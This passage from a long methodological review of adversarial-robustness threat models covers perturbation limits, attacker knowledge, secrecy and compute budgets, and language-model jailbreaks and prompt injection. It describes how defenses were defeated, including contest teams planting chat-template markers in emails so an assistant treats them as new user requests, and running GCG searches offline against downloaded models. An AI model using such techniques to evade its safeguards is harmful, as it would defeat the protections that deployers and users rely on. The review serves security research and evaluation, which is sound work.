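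The ℓ∞ set with a limit of 6/255 fits inside the ℓ2 set with a limit of 1.5, because its longest possible change has an ℓ2 length of about 1.30. A model with 60% robust accuracy at the ℓ2 limit must therefore have at least 60% at the ℓ∞ limit. These comparisons depend on the size of the image. On an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 12. Dong and colleagues therefore divide ℓ2 lengths by the square root of the number of values when they compare ImageNet models that take images of different sizes.

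Some budgets are too large for any model. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, the attacker can turn every picture solid gray. A classifier can give the gray square only one answer, and each of CIFAR-10's ten classes makes up 10% of the pictures, so any claim of more than 10% robust accuracy must be false. Carlini and colleagues write that noise of 0.2 already makes most CIFAR-10 images completely unrecognizable, although people can often still read handwritten digits at 0.3. This also puts the comparison at ε = 0.15 in some doubt, since it is not obvious that a model should recognize pictures with that much noise.

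An exact limit also lets defenders check attacks. In 2024, Jie Zhang and three co-authors, including Nicholas Carlini, reported that an adaptive attack limited to changes of 8/255 had reduced the accuracy of a defense by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan to almost zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the changes far exceeded that limit. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The total change grew to about 16/255 after two rounds and could reach 160/255, or 0.63, which is more than enough to turn any picture gray. Zhang and the co-authors acknowledged the mistake.

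The correction doesn't establish how good the defense is, though. Fort limited his own attack to 8/255 and measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. But he attacked a stronger version of the defense than Zhang and colleagues did.

### Do real attackers keep within an ℓp limit?

Anyone can compute an ℓp distance, so researchers can agree on whether an attack stayed within a stated limit. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real threats poorly, but defend them as a minimum test. They think a model that fails on small changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker, although a model that passes the test may also fail against one.

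Gilmer and colleagues set out to identify realistic attackers. The group included an insider, Ian Goodfellow, who had co-written the paper with the panda experiment and later co-wrote the 2019 guidelines. They inferred a common set of rules for the attacker from well over fifty defense papers, many of which never stated their rules. Under this common set, the attacker receives a random input from the data and may change it by at most ε in some ℓp norm. The group then sorted attackers by the inputs they could really use and looked for an example of each type.

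| What the attacker may submit | An example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that no human could detect | They found no convincing one |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or filmed off a television |
| Anything that looks like a real input to a human | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past both cameras and guards |
| Anything that carries a required content | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still works |
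| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

In many cases, attackers would prefer their changes to be hard to notice but don't need them to be. If an invisible change fails, they can make a visible one or start from a different input. For example, someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the video oddly to evade copyright detection, because viewers will put up with it. The most common example in defense papers was a subtly altered stop sign that a self-driving car misreads, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier. Self-driving cars have to cope with fallen and missing signs anyway.

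They also object that ℓp distance is a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most photographs it is a large change in any ℓp norm. Of two altered images at the same ℓ2 distance from an original, one can look nearly identical to it and the other badly damaged. Raising ε to allow the one-pixel shift doesn't help, because it also allows obvious changes.

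Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) reached a similar view in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, after looking for weaknesses in deployed systems with millions of users. They write that most of the attackers who matter cannot make tiny changes to a model's inputs, and would not be limited to tiny changes if they could. The researchers often found the weakness in ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, where making each model more accurate would not have helped. Their account covers one company's systems, but few writers on either side of the dispute have had access to a working product.

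The argument for using an ℓp limit as a minimum test works only if the real attacker can make the small changes that the test allows. Someone who uploads an image file to a website controls every pixel, so a model that fails at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 fails against them. If the attacker instead puts stickers on a road sign, the camera angle and the light alter every pixel in ways that the attacker can't set. A model could fail the ℓ∞ test and still be hard for this attacker to fool. Authors who use an ℓp limit as a minimum test should therefore state how the attacker's input reaches the model.

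These objections to ℓp limits apply only to research that makes a security claim. Gilmer and colleagues criticized only papers that offered robustness to small changes as protection against attackers, and excluded those that study it to understand how models generalize or how they differ from people.

### Pictures that people misread too

The usual rules also depend on the assumption that a change within ε does not alter the correct label. This assumption is no longer safe at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

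Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained what was then the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier. It correctly classified 93.68% of clean test images and 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255, which left 2,629 images it got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then tried to classify the same altered images. The team called an image valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one of the humans gave it with high confidence. They found 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, the classifier and most of the humans chose the same wrong class.

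If those images no longer match their labels, the classifier wasn't wrong to change its answer. Without them, it scores 7,371 out of 9,273, or 79.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would get about 90% of all the attacked images right, assuming people can classify every image the model could. Their forecast for models with unlimited training data levels off at about the same figure.

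The exact numbers should be treated with some caution. Only three people rated the images, all of them on the team, and they looked only at images that had fooled the model, so removing the invalid ones could only raise its score. The attack also searched for changes that fooled this particular model, and an attack on another model would produce different images. Still, the raters did about 25% better on the unaltered versions of the same pictures, so the pictures' tiny size can't be the whole explanation.

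Fort saw something similar when he showed a lecture audience two pictures that had fooled his defense within the 8/255 limit. Given a short list of classes, most of the audience made the same mistakes as the model, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. Two pictures and a short list are weak evidence by themselves, but they support the same conclusion.

Nobody should therefore expect or want 100% robust accuracy at 8/255. A model that still answered "horse" after the picture had stopped looking like a horse would be counted as robust. The checklist calls for authors to justify any ℓp limit, and the natural way to do this for small pictures is to show people the altered versions.

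The same limit excludes changes that don't stop people from recognizing an image. In a test for *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people classified photographs from ten ImageNet classes with visible geometric patterns laid over them. They were right more than 93% of the time at every difficulty level, with 25 photographs per level, while the accuracy of several models fell sharply from the easiest level on. The patterns change some pixels by far more than 8/255, so an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 would exclude them.

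Training a model to resist small changes does not necessarily teach it to divide pictures into classes as people do, so the limit still matters. Reznik and colleagues tested four ImageNet classifiers trained for robustness at 4/255. They generated 1,008 images on which two of the classifiers gave different answers, and had 60 people choose between the two answers. Each classifier agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images made to produce a disagreement between it and another classifier. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time.

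The chance-level figures are weaker evidence against the classifiers than they seem. The two classifiers disagree on every such image and a person has to side with one of them, so agreement averaged over the classifiers must be about 50%. The figures show only that no classifier agreed with people much more than the others did. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. These agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Robustness within an ℓ∞ limit therefore had not made these models classify images as people do, and authors who want to claim human-like vision need to test for it separately.

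### Language models: where the attacker writes, and who decides

There is no agreed D for text. Inserting the word "not" is a tiny edit that reverses an instruction, while a paraphrase can replace every word without changing the request. Most attackers of language models write whatever they think will work instead of starting from an original text, so they belong in the last two rows of the table of attackers above.

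A threat model for a language model must describe the permitted inputs in words. It should name the channel the attacker writes to, such as the user's message, a web page the model reads, or the model's weights. It should also state what the attacker may change there and what rule or judge decides whether the attack worked. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes a message to get the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker is someone other than the user, who plants text in material the model reads on the user's behalf. A defense against jailbreaks may do nothing against prompt injections, and vice versa.

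Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, give an unusually exact specification for prompt injection. Their attacker can write to documents that a language model retrieves and to the output of tools that it uses, but can't touch the developer's instructions, the user's request, the defense or the scoring program. Each task permits one intervention, such as an extra passage at the end of a document. The attacker's aim is to make the model repeat a planted marker, reveal a secret code from another customer's record, or name a forbidden action. The scoring program searches the answer for the exact string, so no human or model has to judge it. Every attacked task also has a harmless twin, and the reported advantage is

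advantage = (share of attacked runs with the string) − (share of harmless runs with the string)

so the attacker gets no credit for strings that the model would have produced anyway.

Anyone can repeat such a test and get an unambiguous result. Without a defense, the advantage was 0.375. It rose to 0.438 when Alpay and Alpay put markers around the untrusted text and told the model to treat it as data. A combination of filters and access rules brought it to zero.

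The claim is precise but very narrow. The benchmark has eight tasks for each of the three aims, run on two small models, so each defense faced 48 attacks. The rise from 0.375 to 0.438 is a difference of three attacks. The zero for the combined defense is also less impressive than it sounds, because this defense deletes the planted string before the model receives the text, so the model can hardly repeat it. The benchmark also wouldn't count an attack that got the model to reveal the same secret in other words. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that a violation proves insecurity in their test, while the absence of one certifies nothing broader. They also leave out attackers who adapt over several turns or disguise their text. The specification is a good example of how to state a claim, but a developer who needs protection from real attackers would want a much larger set of permitted inputs.

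Some researchers have instead defined the attacker by what they expected the attacker to do. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and alter them. The designers of two safeguards for such models assumed that an attacker would fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on harmful examples, and built the safeguards to prevent this from working. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested the safeguards with simpler methods that need fewer resources and no further training. Attack success rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the safeguard, the model and the set of test questions. The 10% figure slightly understates the starting rate, since one protected model already gave harmful answers to 29% of one set of questions before any attack.

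Whether this refutes the safeguards depends on how one reads the original claim. If the designers promised only that fine-tuning would fail, attacks without fine-tuning lie outside the claim. Kuo and colleagues argue that the simpler attacks belong to the same threat model, and they seem to be right. A person who has the weights and can fine-tune them can also do something easier, and would probably try that first. A threat model that includes this person but counts only fine-tuning excludes other attacks because of the technique they use, and the 2019 guidelines rule out exclusions of that kind. The narrower claim may still be true, but the attackers whom a developer releasing the weights would have to worry about aren't limited to fine-tuning.

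Kuo and colleagues couldn't search for an exact string, because a harmful answer can take many forms. They used another language model as a judge to classify each question and answer as harmful or harmless. Such a judge can recognize paraphrases, but it also makes mistakes, and a false success becomes more likely as the attacker gets more tries. The main results count a question as a success if any of up to 96 variants of an attack produced a harmful answer. If a judge misclassified 1% of harmless answers, and its mistakes were independent, it would label at least one of 96 harmless answers as harmful about 62% of the time. Authors who rely on a judge should name it, report its error rate, and state how many tries each success rate allows.

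In this case the judge's mistakes can't explain the main finding. Kuo and colleagues also picked a single variant using one set of questions and tested it on others, where it succeeded 84% of the time against one of the safeguards.

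## What the attacker is assumed to know

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can attack it in ways that someone typing into a chat window cannot. Most authors describe the attacker's access as white-box, gray-box or black-box. But researchers use the same label for very different attackers, so readers often can't tell from the label which attacks a claim covers.

### One label, several attackers

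"Gray-box" is probably the vaguest of the three terms. The gray-box attacker of Guo and colleagues, mentioned earlier, has the network's weights but doesn't know about the image transformation. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review of detection methods, defines a gray-box attacker as one with limited knowledge of the model, such as its training data. Under that definition, an attacker with none of the network's weights can also be gray-box.

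"Black-box" usually means that the attacker can submit inputs and see outputs. Guo and colleagues' black-box attacker, however, submits nothing to the defended network while preparing an attack. They computed altered images on an ordinary network and then checked whether the same images fooled a network trained on transformed pictures. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) uses the term for someone who attacks the unprotected model without knowing that a detector guards it, whom Guo and colleagues would probably have called a gray-box attacker.

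Even within one paper, attackers with the same label can know different things. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, worked out what each attacker knew in the tests that Mądry and colleagues ran on their adversarial training method. Three of the five attackers were labeled "black-box". By their account, all three had the training data and the original training procedure. Two also knew the exact architecture, while the third knew only a range of possible architectures. One of the three did not know about the defense.

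### A list in place of a label

Athalye and colleagues listed what a defender might reveal or keep secret instead of redefining the terms again, so that authors can go through the items one at a time. The items below are theirs, with some finer distinctions from Fenaux and Kerschbaum.

| Item | What authors can specify | How it helps an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Model architecture | The exact design, or a few likely ones | Building a similar model to practice on |
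| Model weights | Known or secret | Computing gradients directly |
| Training algorithm | The full procedure, or parts of it | Training a close copy |
| Training data | The same data, similar data, or neither | Training a close copy |
| Test-time randomness | The values drawn, or only their distribution | Tuning the attack to one draw, or to the average |
| Query access, if the weights are secret | None, the top label only, or a score for every class | Checking attempts and learning from the answers |

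Athalye and colleagues think that any compelling threat model should assume the attacker at least knows the architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. They don't include the weights in this minimum, so a claim about attackers who lack them can still be legitimate.

Authors need to list what the attacker knows even when they write "white-box". Athalye and colleagues, for example, assumed a white-box attacker with full access to the classifier and the defense, but who knew only the distribution of any test-time randomness, not its values. A reader who took "white-box" to mean knowledge of everything would have assumed a stronger attacker.

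The list has no separate row for a step that changes the input before the model receives it, or for a detector placed beside the model. Fenaux and Kerschbaum treat the defense as a separate category with three levels of knowledge: the attacker may know the defense and its parameters, the defense but not its parameters, or only a set of defenses that might be in place. Authors who use the list should add a row for the defense, because many disputes are about what the attacker knows of it.

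Fenaux and Kerschbaum also give a rule for comparing attackers. They treat each piece of knowledge as an oracle, a source the attacker can consult. One oracle ranks above another if the attacker could efficiently compute the second's answers from the first's. An attacker who sees the scores for all classes can pick out the largest, so scores rank above labels. An attacker with the weights can compute the scores, so weights rank above scores. An attacker can't simply read the architecture off the scores, or the scores off the architecture, so neither ranks above the other.

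Attackers can't all be ranked on a single scale from black-box to white-box. A model that is robust to an attacker who has its weights is, other things being equal, also robust to one who sees only its scores. But if the attacker has the training data and can't query the model, robustness to that attacker implies nothing about robustness to one who can query the model but has no data.

An attacker who has neither the weights nor query access can make up for much of that lack with the training data. Fenaux and Kerschbaum compared published attacks on undefended ImageNet classifiers. The best attack without weights or queries used the training data and procedure to build a substitute model, and it left the classifiers wrong on 93% of images on average. Attackers who could only query the classifiers did better, at 98% or more, and those who had the weights reached 96% to 100%. The comparison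 is rough, because the attacks differed in the changes they allowed and the models they targeted, and the classifiers behind the 93% figure already got about a quarter of ordinary images wrong. None of the substitute-model attacks was tried on a defended model. Still, a developer who trains on public data shouldn't expect much protection from secret weights alone.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second rule required that a cipher system cause no trouble if the enemy obtained it, and another required a key that users could change at will. Cryptographers now call the second rule Kerckhoffs's principle and take it to mean that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

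One reason for the principle is that secret designs get out. *Invitation to Cybersecurity* lists mistakes, espionage, capture and reverse engineering as ways this happens. An army that relies on a secret design has to replace all its equipment after a leak, while one that relies on a secret key only has to change the key. The protection a secret design gives is also hard to estimate, because nobody can calculate how long the design will stay secret, whereas a cryptographer can calculate how long it would take to guess a key of a given length.

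In research, the argument is even simpler. Anyone who publishes a defense has told potential attackers how it works.

Carlini and colleagues ask authors to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. They apply this to black-box threat models too, where the attacker may lack the weights but still knows the defense algorithm. Guo and colleagues accepted this principle and criticized earlier defenses for violating it by relying on assumptions about the attack, such as its number of steps, that an attacker could change. But the gray-box attacker in their experiments didn't know about the image transformation, so those experiments could not show that their defense satisfied the principle.

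### Which secrets a defense may keep

Carlini and colleagues allow a defense to keep a small amount of information secret, as cryptographers do with keys, but they ask authors to justify the secret. It should generally be easy to replace, with an efficient way to generate a new one after a leak. It should also generally be impossible to extract, so that an attacker who queries the system learns nothing about it.

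Randomness that the defender draws anew for every input meets both conditions. The defender replaces it constantly, and if the draws are independent, learning one doesn't help the attacker predict the next. The attacker may know the distribution, just as an attacker may know how a cipher's users generate their keys.

Suppose a defender draws a random vector once and adds it to every output. The defender can easily replace the vector, but an attacker who has the network's weights can extract it with one query. If the network gives the class "cat" a score of 2.0 and the system returns 2.3, the attacker can compute the 2.0 and subtract it to learn that the vector's entry for "cat" is 0.3. The same query reveals the entries for all the other classes, and after the defender changes the vector, one more query reveals the new one. If the system returned only the top label, the attacker would need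 more queries, but the answers would still leak information about the vector.

A secret preprocessing step usually fails the first test. If the secret is the method itself, the defender can't generate a new one on demand and has to invent another defense. Changing the method may also mean retraining the network. Guo and colleagues found that their transformations worked far better when they trained the network on images transformed the same way, and their training set had 1.2 million images. Whether a secret step passes the second test depends on the method. An attacker can send carefully chosen images and study how the answers change, so authors who rely on such a secret should try this themselves.

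For language models, the most common candidate for a secret is the system prompt, the developer's instructions that the model receives before the user's message. A developer can replace it in minutes, but users can try to get the model to repeat it. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes two public contests in which players tried to make a model reveal a secret from its instructions. Unless a developer has good evidence that users can't extract the system prompt, a robustness claim should assume that the attacker has read it.

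### Randomness the attacker cannot see

A defense's measured accuracy can depend heavily on what the attacker knows. Guo and colleagues tested image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from patches of clean photographs, under two assumptions about the attacker, with the same attack method and average size of change. Without an attack, the protected network scored about 70% in both tests. Its accuracy fell to about 66% when the attacker had prepared the images on an ordinary network, and to about 33% when the attacker had the protected network's weights but didn't know about the quilting.

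Athalye and colleagues then also let the attacker know the transformations. They used a different network and allowed only about a sixth as much change, and accuracy fell to 0% even for the strongest transformation.

Guo and colleagues had expected randomness to prevent this. Their version of quilting finds the ten clean patches most similar to each part of the picture and picks one at random. An attacker can't know which patches the defender will pick, so has to find a change that works across the pictures that might result. Guo and colleagues thought this was much harder than fooling the network on one picture, and concluded that randomness was "particularly crucial" to a strong defense.

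It is harder, but someone who knows the distribution can do it without knowing the values. Let t be one random transformation drawn from the distribution T, and let f(t(x)) be the network's score for the class that the attacker wants. The attacker tries to raise the average score over all the draws the defender might make. The gradient of that average equals the average of the gradients, which a sample can approximate:

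∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x))

The attacker runs the transformation k times on their own computer, averages the k gradients, and takes a step in that direction, without needing to see the defender's random draw. Quilting has no usable gradient, so the attacker also needs the approximation described earlier, which treats the transformation as leaving the image unchanged.

The attacker's sample of random draws can be small. Another of the ICLR defenses switched off parts of the network at random, and Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0% by averaging over ten draws per step. A third defense resized each image at random and placed it at a random position in a larger frame, which allows about 12,500 combinations. Its designers had written that an attack covering many more combinations than their own attack did would be computationally "impossible". The averaging attack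 lowered accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues ran the network ten times on each image and counted the image as fooled only if the network got it wrong all ten times.

Fresh randomness was therefore a legitimate secret in all three cases, but it wasn't enough to make the defenses robust. The two tests determine only whether authors may withhold something from the attacker, not whether withholding it helps.

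Guo and colleagues later suggested that the defense might be stronger if parts of the quilting process stayed secret, but this claim can't be tested yet because they didn't specify which parts. They can hardly have meant the algorithm, since they had published their code. The collection of clean patches is a more likely candidate. They picked a million patches at random from ImageNet's training pictures, and a defender could easily pick another million, although the network might then need retraining.

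Carlini and Wagner describe a suitable test for such a secret. Their "limited-knowledge" attacker knows the type of defense and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained defense nor the exact training data. The attacker trains a copy on separate data of similar size and quality, attacks the copy, and then tries the resulting images on the real system. Against quilting, the attacker would pick a million patches of their own. Two random samples of that size from the same photographs would probably produce similar pictures, so keeping the patches secret may not help much. But Athalye and colleagues report no figure for this case, so the suggestion that secrecy helps could still be right.

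### The attacker who does not know about the defense

A defender can make the task easier still by assuming a "zero-knowledge" attacker, who doesn't know there is a defense.

Carlini and Wagner used this attacker only to screen the detectors in their 2017 study. The attack takes little effort because it doesn't need to be adapted to the detector. Even on this easy test, six of the ten detection methods were significantly less effective than previously believed. The methods that did better were then tested against an attacker with full knowledge of them, and all of them failed.

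Carlini and Wagner came to regret that other researchers cited their paper to justify testing only against zero-knowledge attackers. Those researchers treated passing a screening test as the final result.

Authors still cite the 2017 paper for this attacker. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* does, but also defines a "perfect-knowledge" attacker who knows the detector's parameters and has to evade both the model and the detector. The citation does no harm if readers judge robustness by the results for the perfect-knowledge attacker.

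The zero-knowledge assumption holds, at best, for the first few days after a company installs a detector without announcing it. Attackers may be unaware of the detector at first, but if they can query the system, they will notice that attacks which work on similar models keep failing and will start to wonder why.

### Do real attackers know this much?

The opposite complaint is that researchers assume attackers know far more than attackers really do. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about what outsiders could access in their projects. Every kind of attack they considered was possible in some of the projects, but they concluded that researchers often assume the attacker has too much access.

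Only 4.1% of the respondents worked on systems where outsiders had access to both the model and its inputs, which a white-box attack with adversarial examples requires. About 34.6% would be exposed if the attacker didn't need access to the model, but the survey's wording leaves it unclear whether this figure includes the 4.1%. About three quarters said that outsiders had no access to the model, and a quarter said that outsiders also had no access to its training data, inputs or outputs.

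These percentages call for caution because Grosse and colleagues found respondents through personal contacts, social media and online communities, and a quarter of the respondents skipped at least one of the four questions about access. More importantly, the questions covered only the access that companies give to outsiders. They didn't cover what an employee might leak or an intruder might steal, which are the cases Kerckhoffs's principle is meant for. Grosse and colleagues say the real exposure may be larger.

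Secret weights may also protect a company less than the 4.1% suggests. By the two tests of Carlini and colleagues, weights make a poor key, the one part of a design that can stay secret, because replacing them means training the model again and attackers can use queries to build a working copy. In the survey, 35.3% of respondents allowed the kind of access that such copying usually needs. Nearly half said they start with someone else's model and train it further, so an attacker who identifies the original may be able to practice on it.

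Grosse and colleagues have a point about which attackers deserve more study, though their survey doesn't show that white-box claims are defective. The claim "This classifier keeps 47% accuracy against someone who has the weights" may describe an attacker few companies will ever face, but anyone with the weights can test it. If it's true, accuracy is at least 47% against every attacker who knows less and has the same goal and permitted inputs. Researchers already have the weights of their own models, and using them is often the easiest way to find weaknesses that an outsider might find with more effort.

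A defense that fails against an attacker who has the model's weights might still be good enough for a company that only lets outsiders send queries. Researchers who test only the white-box case would never find this out. To do so, they need to make a second claim about the weaker attacker and test it with attacks designed for that level of access. The failure of a few standard black-box attacks isn't enough to support that claim.

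### How language-model researchers state knowledge

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines three levels of access to a language model. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and weights, and can observe the model's internal states and compute gradients. A black-box attacker "with logits" can submit any input and see the model's scores for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A "generation only" attacker sees only the text the model produces. At all three levels, the paper assumes that the attacker knows how the system is designed.

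The three levels are clearer than "black-box" alone because they specify what the attacker sees after each query. They don't cover the training data, the training algorithm or the system prompt, so authors who adopt them should still go through the longer list.

The difference between the levels also matters less for language models than it did for image classifiers. With gradients, attacks on image classifiers were reliable and took little compute. Nasr and colleagues, who broke all twelve defenses they tested, describe current gradient attacks on language models as unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on the text, such as automated search or human trial and error. Many of these methods need only the model's answers, so hiding the weights gives a developer less protection.

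Abdelnabi and colleagues, who organized the public prompt injection contest LLMail-Inject, were more specific about what attackers knew. They list what they disclosed to the 839 participants and what they withheld. Participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant that read a user's mail, and tried to make it send a message the user hadn't asked for.

| Participants knew | Participants did not know |
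|---|---|
| How the assistant selected emails to read | The system prompt |
| What counted as success | The exact markers placed around untrusted text |
| How the defenses worked, with links to papers, public write-ups or the classifiers themselves where available | The exact names of the email-sending tool and its arguments |
| Which parts of the goal each submission had achieved | The text that the model wrote in response |

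The organizers disclosed the defenses to test motivated attackers who could adapt, and because they expected real attackers to have general knowledge of published methods. Most of the withheld details meet the two tests reasonably well. The markers and the tool's name included random characters, which a developer can easily change. The system prompt was harder to extract than usual because participants never saw the model's replies.

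That protection depends on who the attacker is. A stranger who sends an email to someone else's assistant doesn't see what it writes. But if the assistant is a commercial product, the stranger may be able to open an account, question their own copy, and learn the system prompt before sending anything. The contest's results apply most directly to attackers who haven't done this. The contest did, however, tell attackers which parts of an attack had worked, which few real victims would do.

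Participants also used public knowledge to get around some of the secrecy. They didn't know the exact markers the defense used, but many language models rely on published markers to show where a user's message begins. The top-ranked teams often put such markers in their emails to make the model treat the text that followed as a new request from its user. The organizers removed these markers from submissions in the second phase.

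Abdelnabi and colleagues have since released the contest's code and the full details of every defense except a Microsoft text classifier, for which they published only the outputs. Anyone who sets up the same defenses today should therefore assume that attackers have read the prompts. Replaying the contest's emails doesn't test the defenses against such attackers, because the people who wrote those emails had not seen the prompts.

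## How much computation and how many attempts the attacker gets

An attacker who knows exactly how a defense works still needs computing time to turn that knowledge into an attack, and may need many attempts against the real system. Authors who allow the attacker too little of either will overstate the defense's robustness.

### Why a threat model should not cap computation

A gradient attack improves an altered image step by step, so an evaluator has to decide when to stop. Carlini and colleagues write that few reasonable threat models let an attacker compute 100 steps but not 1,000. A real attacker can leave the program running. No fixed number of steps is enough to test every defense. White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 generally need fewer than 100 or 1,000 steps, but black-box attacks can need over 100,000 queries, and some white-box attacks have needed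 a million steps. Carlini and colleagues therefore suggest plotting attack success against the number of steps and continuing until the curve is flat.

Athalye and colleagues explain why with an example. Suppose two defenses are equally robust, but finding an adversarial example takes one second against one and ten seconds against the other. The slower attack doesn't make its target more robust, because robust accuracy doesn't depend on how long a successful change takes to find. The delay also gives little protection in practice. If a graphics processor rents for $2 an hour, the extra nine seconds cost the attacker half a cent.

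Researchers who use attacks to look for rare failures, with no attacker in mind, have even less reason to stop early, because a failure counts however long it takes to find. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming an "infinitely thorough" adversary whatever the motive for the test.

### Two attacks that seemed too expensive

The random resizing defense described earlier shows how an unstated limit on computation can inflate a result. Cihang Xie and colleagues tested their defense against three attackers. The first ignored the random step, and the second assumed a single fixed size and position for the image. The third and strongest looked for a change that worked on a small, fixed set of sizes and positions, and reduced accuracy to 32.8% on images that the network had originally classified correctly. Xie and colleagues dismissed a broader attack as impossible to compute and said it might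 not converge.

The averaging attack that brought accuracy down to 0% needed only a sample of the combinations at each step, though going through all of them would be slow. The error of an average estimated this way depends on the sample size and on how much the gradients vary, and hardly at all on how many combinations exist. Pollsters rely on the same fact when they question a thousand people in a country of millions. Athalye and colleagues also explained that the original attack did so badly because the changes it found suited its fixed set of combinations and often failed on others.

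PixelDefend, by Yang Song and colleagues, cleans each picture before classification. It uses a model that estimates how probable a picture is, and adjusts the picture value by value to make it more probable, without changing any value by more than a set limit. Song and colleagues reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 with an ordinary classifier. To attack the whole system with exact gradients, an attacker would have to compute them back through thousands of successive adjustments. Song and colleagues dismissed such an attack because it takes a lot of computation and because the gradient tends to shrink to nothing along the way.

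Athalye and colleagues avoided both problems by using an approximate gradient for the cleaning step, as they had for image quilting. Accuracy fell to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

In both cases, the defense paper estimated the computation needed for one way of carrying out the attack, but another way needed much less. If the threat model had set a numerical limit, such as a maximum number of gradient computations, critics could have checked whether the new attack stayed within it. Without a limit, readers could not tell how far the 32.8% and the 46% depended on a guess about computation.

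### The case for counting costs

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), a team that included researchers from Meta and Norton, argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that threat models must include the costs to both the attacker and the defender. They reason that no system is foolproof, so security measures work by making attacks more expensive or more likely to be punished. A company should therefore estimate how likely an attack is, given what it would cost and earn the attacker, and how much damage it would do. It should pay for a defense only if the defense costs much less than the damage it prevents.

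Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, whose first layer looks for automated behavior and blocks anyone who sends repeated queries within a short time. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer caught them, and may get different responses to the same post. An attack that needs 100,000 queries is therefore not a realistic threat to such a system. Real attackers also seem to prefer methods that take little effort. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 100 phishing pages that had confused a commercial detector and found blurred logos, cropped images and altered company names, but little that looked like a gradient attack.

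The resources an attack requires are hard to measure, however, and query counts can be misleading. In a 2021 contest, participants altered ten phishing pages to try to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners, a team of two, used the fewest queries but needed all 42 days of the contest. The third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The team that used nearly 10,000 queries had probably automated the work and spent little effort on it.

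The winners worked for less than the full 42 days, because they deliberately waited to see how others did. But they had first planned a method that needed many queries, and switched to careful manual work when they saw the leader had used only a few hundred. A tight query limit may similarly lead attackers to use more time and skill instead of giving up.

Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers may appropriately assume attackers with perfect knowledge who can break any system, so their disagreement with Athalye and colleagues is smaller than it looks. A company needs to know both whether an attack exists and whether anyone would spend the resources to carry it out. Researchers can address the second question by reporting how much computation and how many attempts their strongest attack used, alongside the model's accuracy under that attack. If they leave out attacks that they think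 need too many resources, readers can't learn either from the accuracy figure.

### Limits that defenders enforce

A threat model can include a limit on queries if the defender enforces it. For example, a service that locks an account after 50 refused requests prevents any more from that account. Without enforcement, a limit of 50 requests is only the author's guess about when attackers will give up.

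Authors who rely on an enforced limit should say what it counts, when it resets and what keeps an attacker from opening more accounts. Twenty accounts with 50 requests each allow 1,000 attempts. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) notes that providers may also apply stricter filters to accounts with repeated violations, which makes repeated tests of such systems less consistent.

A query limit doesn't restrict what attackers do on their own machines. GCG, a gradient attack on language models, searches for a short string that gets a harmful request answered. It makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all. No capped account would allow that many, but an attacker can run the search on a downloaded model and send only the result to the target. Luo and Han tested prompts prepared this way on 100 harmful requests, with 15 queries for each. GPT-3.5 answered 99 of the requests,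 compared with 56 when they sent the plain requests 15 times. Claude Sonnet 4 answered only two, compared with five when asked plainly.

How much a limit on attempts helps also depends on the model being attacked. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) tests an automated attack with different numbers of attempts and reports that a limit can significantly protect stronger models but makes little difference for weaker ones, because the attack tends to succeed against them within the first few attempts.

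Computation can be a real barrier if an attack needs enough of it. Nasr and colleagues assume that attackers have a great deal of computing power, but they don't rule out defenses that depend on computational hardness, as ciphers do. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a billion computers each trying a billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. A defense that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours offers no comparable protection, because an attacker can rent the cluster for a day, or a larger one for an hour.

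### One try or a thousand

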